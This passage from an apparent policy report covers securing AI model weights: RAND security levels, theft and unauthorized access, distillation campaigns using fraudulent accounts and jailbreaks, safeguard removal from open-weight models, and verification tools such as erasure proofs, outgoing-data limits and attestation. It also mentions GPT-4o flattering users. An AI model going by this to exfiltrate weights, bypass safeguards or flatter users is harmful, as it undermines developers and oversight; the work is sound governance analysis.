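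RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Part of the difficulty is that a company earns money from its weights only while they are on computers that serve customers, usually over the internet, whereas a government can leave a warhead in a guarded bunker for years. SL5 exempts this use from full isolation, but RAND thought that securing it would require new hardware.

At least one leading company seems to have been close to SL3 in 2025. That May, Anthropic said it had adopted stricter security for its model Claude Opus 4, mainly against criminal groups and other attackers without state backing. It did not claim protection against state programs that specifically targeted it, or against sophisticated insiders. SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic's standard fell somewhat short of it. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels as targets for models with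 particular dangerous abilities. These were the companies' own accounts and goals, and outsiders cannot easily check them because publishing detailed defenses would help attackers.

### Why a theft could go unnoticed

A thief who copies the weights leaves the original file in place, so a company can discover the theft only by noticing the intrusion or the outgoing data. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

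Companies may also keep quiet about intrusions they discover. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI had told its employees and board but not the public.

An insider can go undetected for a long time. Starting in May 2022, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI chips and data centers to a personal account over about a year. Google found out only in late 2023, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Model weights would have been harder to copy unnoticed, because those of a leading model fill about a terabyte.

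The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that no theft has happened. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a state has stolen a certain model, and that one in ten such thefts would become public. If no report appears, the analyst should lower the estimate only to about 18 percent. A government could tell treaty inspectors in good faith that nobody else had its model and be wrong.

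A rival can also learn a lot without taking any weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up study, covers the techniques and design knowledge developers use to build models. These are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and a spy can learn some of them in a short conversation. Weights are easier to protect because a company can keep them in a few guarded places.

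### Unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. It gave access only to selected organizations, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat group had begun using the model on the day of the announcement. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies training services.

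Despite its headline, the article describes people using a hosted model and does not report that they obtained its weights. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a claim of unauthorized access through a contractor's system. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks and still had access at the time.

The owner of a hosted model can end this kind of access by canceling an account, changing a password or shutting the model down, and may have records of what the intruders asked. A developer whose weights have leaked cannot shut down the copies or record how they are used. Cutting off access to a hosted model does not, however, recover the answers it has already given, which an outsider could use to train another model.

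David Lindner, a security executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, inferred that China had already breached the model too, though the incident does not establish this. It does show that a company can choose its customers carefully and still lose control through a contractor. About 40 companies had permission to use the model, and Lindner thought that thousands of their employees probably had access. As with the LLaMA files, each additional person with access added to the risk, but this time the owner had a way to respond.

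### How soon open models catch up

Outsiders who want the abilities of a closed model can also wait for an open-weight model to match it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this delay with a combined index of AI tests. For each open-weight model, it found the date when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score.

On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These figures depend partly on the date of measurement. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores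 earlier with private models, so the closed developers' true lead could be longer.

The size of the measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models trail by roughly 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

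Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are somewhat longer than Raschka's figure for Kimi. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this result to October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the long attack it only matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier.

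AISI warned in July that open models might not repeat the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview made in April. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later found that Kimi did about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Anyone could download a model of that strength by November, about five months after Claude Mythos 5 appeared and seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview.

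If this pattern continues, even perfect security around a publicly available closed model would keep its abilities from others for only a few months, and stealing it would save a rival about the same amount of time. But open models catch up because their developers keep training. If a treaty stopped all training of stronger models, open models would no longer catch up, and theft would become more attractive because the weights of the best closed models would stay valuable for as long as the treaty lasted.

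### The arguments for and against open release

Some benefits of open weights come from the same permanence that makes them hard to control. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and the developer cannot later change the model or take it away. NTIA also argued that open weights let people with fewer resources take part in AI research and keep a few large companies from controlling the market. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that the release of China's DeepSeek-R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the state of the art.

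Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far. Low prices help both small companies testing their defenses and criminals.

The main argument against open release is that users can remove a model's safeguards. A company that hosts a model can screen requests and ban abusive customers, but anyone who runs the weights privately can switch off the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have already modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

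The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, without modification, refused none of the hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI. Its successor, GLM-5.3, had safeguards, but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in 64 to 100 percent of attempts. The same techniques did not work on protected Claude models. The researchers published this through Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, though SaferAI's results for the earlier model also suggest weak safeguards.

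How much harm these abilities will cause is less certain. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there may not carry over to a well-protected company. An experiment on the Firefox web browser came closer to real conditions. Firefox's developers publish corrected code before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 of computing each. Patches still make exploits useless eventually, but cheap models give attackers a better chance to strike before the patches reach users.

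Defenders can use the months before open models catch up. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had overtaken the dispute about who should have access to Mythos, but this seems too strong. Participants in Anthropic's restricted program used their head start to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Later open-weight models cannot exploit the flaws that participants fixed in time. But the head start was short, and finding a flaw is often quicker than getting everyone to install the fix.

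A developer that has published a model's weights can't fix later problems for every user. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then reverted the update after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month. If someone found a similar problem in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it.

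Governments would still have some influence over who runs a published model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each and need at least 18 H100 chips to hold them. Most people would have to rent that much hardware, and a government could order hosting companies in its country to stop offering the model. This would make the model harder to access but would not remove copies already downloaded, and it would not work for long with smaller models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer's graphics card matched the leading models of a year or less before.

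A rule on releases therefore has to take effect before publication, and developers may leave little time for it. Moonshot first offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on October 23, 2026, and promised to release the full weights by November 4 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). That schedule gave outsiders 12 days to test the model while Moonshot could still withdraw it. OpenAI had spent nine months deciding whether to publish all of GPT-2.

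## Export control of weights and copying by distillation, 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the United States issued a rule requiring companies to get a license before sending the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. The government abandoned the rule four months later. By 2026 American officials were complaining mostly about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers without obtaining the weights.

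### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule extended the bureau's existing restrictions on sales of advanced chips. It also added an entry to the list of controlled goods, 4E091, for the weights of any model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

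For a simple model, the rule counts six operations per weight per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with a trillion weights, all used for every token, would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. A state with 1,000 H100 chips running at a fifth of their rated speed would need almost eight years for that run. The count includes later fine-tuning but not collecting training data. The Bureau of Industry and Security regarded computation as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

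Sending the weights abroad counted as an export, even to a company's own data center. Moving them on to a third country, or to a different user in the same foreign country, also required a license. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export law. Applicants could expect a refusal unless the destination was one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could store weights in most other places without an individual license if they met security conditions. This exception did not cover China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

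The rule did not count using a model over the internet as an export of its weights, and it added no restrictions on such use. A customer in a country that could not receive the weights could still send questions to a model in an American data center. The bureau wanted other countries to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places.

It also treated chips and weights differently. For most countries outside the partner group, it capped the computing power each could import from 2025 to 2027 at the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, and officials would count licensed shipments toward that cap. Weights had no such allowance. The bureau reasoned that a single diversion could give a terrorist group permanent access to everything a model can do, so officials had to decide whether to trust each recipient.

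### A threshold set by the best open model

The rule did not apply to published weights. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. A developer could therefore avoid the license requirement by publishing its weights, much as the encryption rules of the 1990s allowed people to export code in a printed book.

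People who modified an open-weight model were also exempt if the extra computation they used stayed within a limit. The binding text of the rule set this limit at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or, if higher, a quarter of the computation needed to match the best open model, but the bureau's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.

Closed models weaker than the best open model were also exempt, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. Officials would estimate how many operations it would take to train a model as capable as the best open one, using the most efficient published methods. The threshold for needing a license was the higher of that estimate and 10²⁶ operations. If a company had trained a closed model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and someone then released an open model that would take 3 × 10²⁶ to match, the closed model would no longer need a license.

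The best open model from any country would thus have determined which American weights stayed under control. Since open models have recently trailed closed ones by months, the requirement might have covered each new model for less than a year. That delay could still have been useful, for the same reasons as other delays, but it would not have put a lasting limit on who held a given capability.

### The rescission

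On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the AI diffusion rule. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the rule, promised a formal notice of rescission and said a replacement would follow. The federal record of the rule (BIS, 2025) links to an entry on the regulatory agenda whose title begins with "Rescinding". The government never enforced the control on weights, so its history provides no evidence about whether such a control can work.

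In 2026 American policy on copying turned to distillation. The White House, the State Department, three security agencies and a committee of the House of Representatives all addressed it. They were concerned with the use of hosted models, which the 2025 rule had deliberately excluded.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer first collects a large set of questions about the skills it wants, such as fixing software bugs. A program sends these to the teacher and saves the answers. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes campaigns that query a model millions of times through its API, the connection that lets other software use a hosted model. The developer then discards bad answers. This is easy to automate for code, because a computer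 can run each answer and keep only those that pass a test.

The last step is ordinary training, in which the student learns to predict the teacher's answers. After enough examples, the student also answers new questions much as the teacher would.

A developer that owns both models can also record the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which reveals more than the chosen token alone. Outsiders usually see only the text, so they value the teacher's chain of thought, the working it writes out before its final answer. The student learns a method from this working but very little from a correct answer alone. Many developers hide or summarize the working, partly to make distillation harder.

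Distillation can be very cheap. In March 2023, Stanford researchers collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model for less than $500. With those examples and less than $100 of computing, they turned the smallest LLaMA model into a passable chatbot called Alpaca.

A student model's learning depends on the questions used to train it. Researchers at Berkeley found in 2023 that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style well enough to impress human raters, but hardly improved on tasks that the examples did not cover. Distillation worked much better in a narrower field when DeepSeek applied it to its own models. The company trained a model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its larger R1 model. The smaller model solved about 73 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained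 it by trial and error instead.

Distillation may not transfer the teacher model's safeguards to the student. If the student is trained only on useful answers, its training data contains no refusals, so its developer has to add safeguards separately.

Distillation, like a theft of weights, leaves the teacher model's owner with its model intact, but in distillation the weights never leave the owner's computers. Those computers send only text across the border, usually for a fee. As with any hosted model, the owner can close suspicious accounts but cannot take back answers already sent.

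### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 three American developers described attempts to distill their models. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically harvesting outputs. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at the reasoning of its Gemini models.

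The White House made the accusation official on April 23, when its science and technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* quotes his description of tens of thousands of proxy accounts, which conceal who is asking, and of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), he said that the copies could not replicate the full capabilities of American models but were similar enough to sell at a lower price.

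The memorandum proposed few penalties. A summary by Fudan University lists information sharing between government and companies, joint work on defenses, and a plan to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that these measures would worry Chinese developers. TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports that the State Department also sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with other governments.

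The most detailed account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory published on September 8 by the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. It says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

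The advisory also describes how the companies got access. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They sent requests through cloud providers, through resellers whose systems hide the customer's details, and through a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If one route closed, software automatically switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers, in case the American developers were deliberately degrading them. The agencies recommend that developers subtly alter responses to suspected distillers. Honest customers who came under suspicion would also get worse answers.

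The agencies claim that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* notes that Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling it in July. If he was right, Moonshot began copying the model's skills within about seven weeks of its release.

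### How much distillation explains

China rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called the accusations unfounded and attributed China's progress to "technological self-reliance and strength" (Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry also called the claims groundless, but added that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

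The American agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to the false accounts, the breach of the developers' terms of use and the scale of the copying. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that American technology companies are divided on the issue.

The larger disagreement is about how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. The agencies call it "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. A report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and recommends penalizing those who extract them illicitly. Neither the number of tokens nor the list of targets is enough to establish these claims.

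The advisory says that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. But DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after that, so they could only have helped train later versions. Answers from older models such as GPT-4o could have helped train the original versions, which drew most of the attention to cheap Chinese AI. One of the models listed for Moonshot, gpt-oss-20b, is open-weight, so using its answers would not require a false account.

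The volumes also look small next to an ordinary training run. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported averaged 2,000 tokens each, they totaled 32 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, over 400 times as many. This comparison understates the value of the answers, because a few billion tokens of expert work on chosen problems can improve a model more than as much web text. But it suggests that distillation mostly affects the later stages of training, and that the companies still had to build the model that learned from the answers.

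The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for a strong American model in 2025, all 32 billion tokens would have cost only about $480,000. The more important omission is what the American developers had spent on building the models being distilled. DeepSeek had said that its figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments.

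Distillation probably saved Chinese developers time and money, but the public evidence does not show how far behind they would be without it. A better test would be to cut off their access and see whether they slow down, but this is difficult while they have other models to distill. In November 2026, according to Reuters, Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic had cut off its access (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*).

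### From permitted use to new production

Distillation complicates a treaty that limits training but not inference, because inference on one model can supply training data for another. Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. One state sells access to a strong model, and a second state has a weaker model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which uses about 37 billion weights for each token. The second state's developers buy 32 billion tokens of the stronger model's answers and train their own model on them. At six operations per weight per token, this takes about 7 × 10²¹ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the limit. The training would take about five hours on 1,000 H100s running at a fifth of their rated speed. The second state has narrowed the gap without a prohibited training run or stolen weights.

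The 2025 rule addressed this problem in a technical note to 4E091. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations use unpublished data generated by a single other model, the operations spent generating that data count toward the total for the model being trained (the student). If the weights of the model that generated the data (the teacher) are unpublished, the operations that trained it count too. A student trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations would normally fall far below the threshold, but if a fifth of those operations used unpublished answers from a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the student's weights would need a license.

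The note would not have covered campaigns of the size Anthropic described, since 32 billion tokens are only about 0.2 percent of V3's training data. It also would not have applied to student models with published weights, which include many of the Chinese models in question. Negotiators could choose a lower percentage, but inspectors would then have to examine a developer's training data and trace its sources. That would be intrusive, and the web already contains a lot of AI-written text that developers can collect unintentionally.

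Inference can also help developers produce models without supplying training data. According to the advisory, MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to write and analyze its own software. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, and worries that each distilled generation will help Chinese developers build the next one faster. A limit on training would therefore also need rules on inference. States could require companies to identify their customers, limit how much each customer may extract, or keep the chain of thought hidden. All the states with strong models would have to apply such rules, since distillers can move to any teacher model still open to them.

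Distillation is still a less complete and more difficult way to copy a model than copying its weights. The student in the example needed only five hours of extra training because it had already been trained. Training V3 from the beginning took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which would occupy the same 1,000 chips for about three months. A developer can skip that run by downloading an open-weight model, as the Stanford team did in effect with LLaMA. But a small or weak student can learn only part of what a stronger teacher can do, and imitation alone rarely takes a student beyond its teacher. If a treaty stopped the training of stronger models, distillation would help other states catch up with the best existing model, but they would need large training runs of their own to go much further.

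The student also needs chips after training, because it runs on its owner's hardware. Defense One reports that advocacy groups have used the distillation campaigns to argue for stricter controls on chip exports to China. Such controls would not stop a company from collecting answers, but they would limit how large a student it could train and how many users that student could serve.

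## Technical ways to count, contain or delete copies, 2010 to 2026

To enforce a limit on copies of a model, inspectors would have to recognize a copy, confirm that its owner had deleted it, and follow it when it moved. They can do this with missiles because missiles are large objects. Engineers have tried to make the same checks possible for files, mostly by adapting tools from computer security. These tools usually protect an owner from outsiders, but under a treaty the suspected cheat may be a government that controls the building, the chips and the file. A method that stops thieves may therefore not convince a rival state that the government is keeping to the limit.

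### Registering models

The simplest register would list each model by its cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, commonly 256 bits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it. A state can give the hash to an inspector without revealing the weights. If the inspector later hashes a file on a server and gets the registered number, the file is an exact copy of the registered model.

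However, identical copies all have the same hash, so the register can count models but not copies. It also fails if the file changes slightly, because changing one weight out of a trillion produces an unrelated hash even though the model works as well as before.

Developers also change weights for ordinary reasons, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that companies often modify a model between outside testing and release. They suggest a cryptographically secure audit trail that links each new version to the one before it. An inspector could use it to check whether a model is a slightly modified version of a registered one. The trail would not include versions that someone made secretly from a copy.

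Fingerprinting can be used to identify some altered copies. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, uses the term for methods that verify a model's identity or origin. Some embed a mark by changing the weights. A developer could give each authorized holder a differently marked copy and trace a leak to that holder, but anyone who copied the file would also copy the mark, so marks would not reveal how many copies exist.

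Other methods use properties the model already has. *FNF* (2026) describes one that compares patterns of activity inside two models given the same inputs. If one model derives from the other, the patterns are consistent, even if someone has repackaged the weights in a different architecture. The method is meant to expose developers who copy a model and claim to have trained it from scratch.

In such disputes the suspect model is usually available for testing, but a treaty inspector would first have to find the file and get permission to observe it running. Fingerprinting could help inspectors classify a model they have found, but not find hidden ones. It also relies on inherited weights, so it may not connect a distilled model to its teacher.

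### Proving that a machine is empty

Showing inspectors an empty folder does little to prove that a state has deleted a model as agreed, since the file may be elsewhere on the same machine. In 2010, Perito and Tsudik's *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* proposed a stronger test for small devices such as industrial sensors. The inspector's computer sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold. A small program in the device's read-only memory writes them over everything else, and the device then sends them all back.

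The test works because random data cannot be compressed. A device that secretly keeps 100 bits of old data has no room for 100 of the random bits and has to guess them, with a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of success, or less than one in 10³⁰. In a version that sends less data back, the device returns only a short code calculated from all the random data with a key. The key has to arrive last, because a device that already had it could calculate the code as the data arrived, without storing the data.

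The inspector must know how much memory the device has, and the device must not communicate with anyone else during the test. The hardware must also be unaltered, and Perito and Tsudik note that a software test cannot rule out alterations. A company checking its own sensors can meet these conditions more easily than an inspector visiting a government that built the machines. That inspector would also need physical access to verify the memory and disconnect the cables.

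AI servers have far more memory than sensors do. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes early experiments by the engineering firm Amodo Design. A full rack might need 500 terabytes of random data, which would take two to three hours to send over a normal link of 400 gigabits per second. Amodo instead had the server generate the data from a short random seed. The server fills its memory with a long series of hashes, each calculated from earlier ones, and the inspector asks for entries at random.

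The server has to answer within a time limit, which Amodo assumed to be 1 millisecond. The processor it tested could calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, while recreating a missing entry would take at least 65,536. A correct answer within the limit therefore shows that the server had stored the entry.

Amodo estimated from these tests that wiping one server tray with Nvidia's GB200 chips would take about 43 minutes, not counting its disks. With 15 terabytes of disk storage, it could take more than 24 hours. A weekly wipe would use about 0.4 percent of the tray's time without disks but at least 14 percent with them. Inspectors have to wipe all connected storage at once, or data could move from one part to another. Some memory must also hold the wiping program. Amodo hopes to keep this below 1 gibibyte, about a thousandth the size of the illustrative 1-terabyte model.

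A successful test proves that one machine was empty at one time, but the state may have another copy in a different building. If inspectors think there is a 5 percent chance that the state kept an undeclared disk, wiping every declared machine twice doesn't change that chance. This is the completeness problem that nuclear inspectors faced in South Africa, but without the physical evidence that nuclear archaeology relies on.

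*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise separates checking declared uses of AI chips from showing that there are no undeclared ones. It focuses on uses that occupy thousands of chips for several months. But a hidden copy of the illustrative model could run on 16 H100 chips. At the earlier estimate of 130 tasks per chip per day, those chips could do about 2,000 tasks a day, the work of about 260 people. That is small compared with a national AI program, but it could matter if the copy were used to find flaws in other countries' computers.

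Erasure tests are more useful for checking that a known machine holds nothing besides its declared model. Inspectors could wipe the machine, load the registered weights and monitor what enters and leaves. This would make declared chips harder to use for undeclared work, but it would not find a hidden disk.

### Keeping weights in monitored data centers

Inspectors would not need to search for copies if the weights had never left a few known buildings. Scher and Thiergart propose keeping a model in the data center that trained it, or moving it to only a few others. They warn that strong security for weights "may be the only chance to monitor inference". To verify how a state uses a model, inspectors must know about every running copy and apply the agreed oversight to each, so a single escaped copy defeats the arrangement.

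Companies already have a commercial reason to protect their weights from theft. A treaty also requires the owner's government to show other states that it has not made a secret copy. The buildings that hold the weights would need guards, cameras and access rules that a rival could verify, because a security system run entirely by the owner would not stop the owner from making copies.

Encrypted execution could limit which chips can run a model. Each authorized chip has a private key that never leaves it. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this key can unlock them, and the chip decrypts them inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine cannot read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists hardware isolation and attestation of the running program among its guarantees. Anyone can still copy the encrypted file,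 but they cannot run the model without an authorized chip.

Encrypting a model so that only chips with the keys can run it would restore part of the stockpile logic. If 1,000 chips had keys, inspectors could count the chips and ignore the number of encrypted files. But a secret unencrypted copy would bypass the control, so the protection would have to start during training. The chips would also have to keep their keys secret. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the chips could withstand physical attacks without substantial hardening, and a state can examine chips in its own data center for as long as it likes. In 2024, Nvidia's version of this protection for the H100 worked only with single chips, while the illustrative model needs at least 13.

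MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* considers making weights physical by building them permanently into the metal of a chip. Such a chip could run only that model, and a state that gave one away would have one fewer. But each model would need its own manufacturing process, and the design of leading models changes often. The developer would also have to prove that it had deleted every copy of the original file.

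Scher and Thiergart also discuss having one monitored data center do a small but essential part of every computation, such as one layer of the model, while unmonitored chips do the rest. Inspectors could then monitor all inference from one building. This would work only if nobody could steal or recreate the monitored part, and whether that can be prevented remains speculative.

### Limiting outgoing data

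A data center can also limit how much information leaves it. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes leave, a thief cannot have taken more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever the method. The limit therefore holds even if nobody recognizes the attack. The 1-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits, and dividing that number by the permitted rate gives the minimum time needed to send it out.

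| Limit on outgoing data | Time for 1 terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years |

These times assume that all the permitted outgoing data is weights. A compressed version half the size would take half as long, so defenders should base the limit on the smallest version still worth stealing. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written for RAND's highest security level, says hardware should enforce the limit so that it holds even if an attack goes undetected, and adds monitoring as a further defense. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already limits outgoing data. The paper recommends allowing a message to leave an inference server only if it matches an incoming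 request.

The limit has to be high enough to serve honest customers. The state with 1,000 H100s in the earlier example processes about 750,000 tokens per second. At 4 bytes per token, sending all of them out would take 24 megabits per second, which is enough to copy out the whole model in under four days. But most of these tokens are input or intermediate working that customers do not need. If only one token in a hundred is sent out, a limit of 0.24 megabits per second is enough, and copying out the weights would take more than a year.

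*SL5 Standard for AI Security* suggests this approach, including removing the model's reasoning before an answer leaves the protected area. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates that common streaming services add about 200 bytes of formatting to each output token, or 50 times as much data as the token itself. A service that removed this formatting could use a much lower limit.

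Limits on outgoing data become less effective as a service grows. A data center with 100,000 chips would need to send customers 100 times as much data, but the model would be no larger. Even if only one token in a hundred left the data center, the outgoing data could carry the weights out in four days. Limits therefore suit a model with restricted use better than one serving the public.

Limits on outgoing data also do little against distillation. At 1 megabit per second, the 32 billion tokens in the earlier example (about 128 gigabytes) could leave in 12 days, while the weights would need 93. A limit low enough to stop this would also keep many honest customers from getting their answers.

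Weights sometimes have to move for legitimate reasons, such as from the data center that trained them to one better suited to inference. A reader of Cankaya's verification proposal suggested comparing the hash of the data leaving one monitored site with the hash of the data arriving at the other. Nuclear inspectors similarly compare what a plant says it shipped with what the receiver measured. Matching hashes would show that the same data arrived, but inspectors would also have to make sure nobody copied it on the way.

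### Inspecting a model without taking it

An inspector with full access to a model's weights could leave with a copy of the model. Nuclear inspectors may learn secrets about a warhead's design, which is why governments restrict what they can see, but counting a warhead does not give them the warhead or its plutonium. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, treats the risk to model weights as part of a wider conflict between transparency and security. A state has to reveal enough to show compliance, but each disclosure may help a rival.

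Attestation reduces how much the state has to reveal. A chip calculates a hash of the program and weights it has loaded, then signs the result with its private key. The inspector verifies the signature and compares the hash with the register. This confirms that a particular chip loaded a particular model, and the inspector sees only a short number. Scher and Thiergart suggest using the method to check that a state is using the same model that inspectors tested.

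Other forms of attestation prove facts about a model without revealing the model. *PAL*M* (2026) is designed to do this for large generative models, in response to rules on matters such as accuracy and the origin of training data. An earlier system, Laminator, worked for simpler models but did not scale, partly because large datasets do not fit in a chip's protected memory. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending attestation to whole data centers and combining it with tamper-evident cameras that third parties could access.

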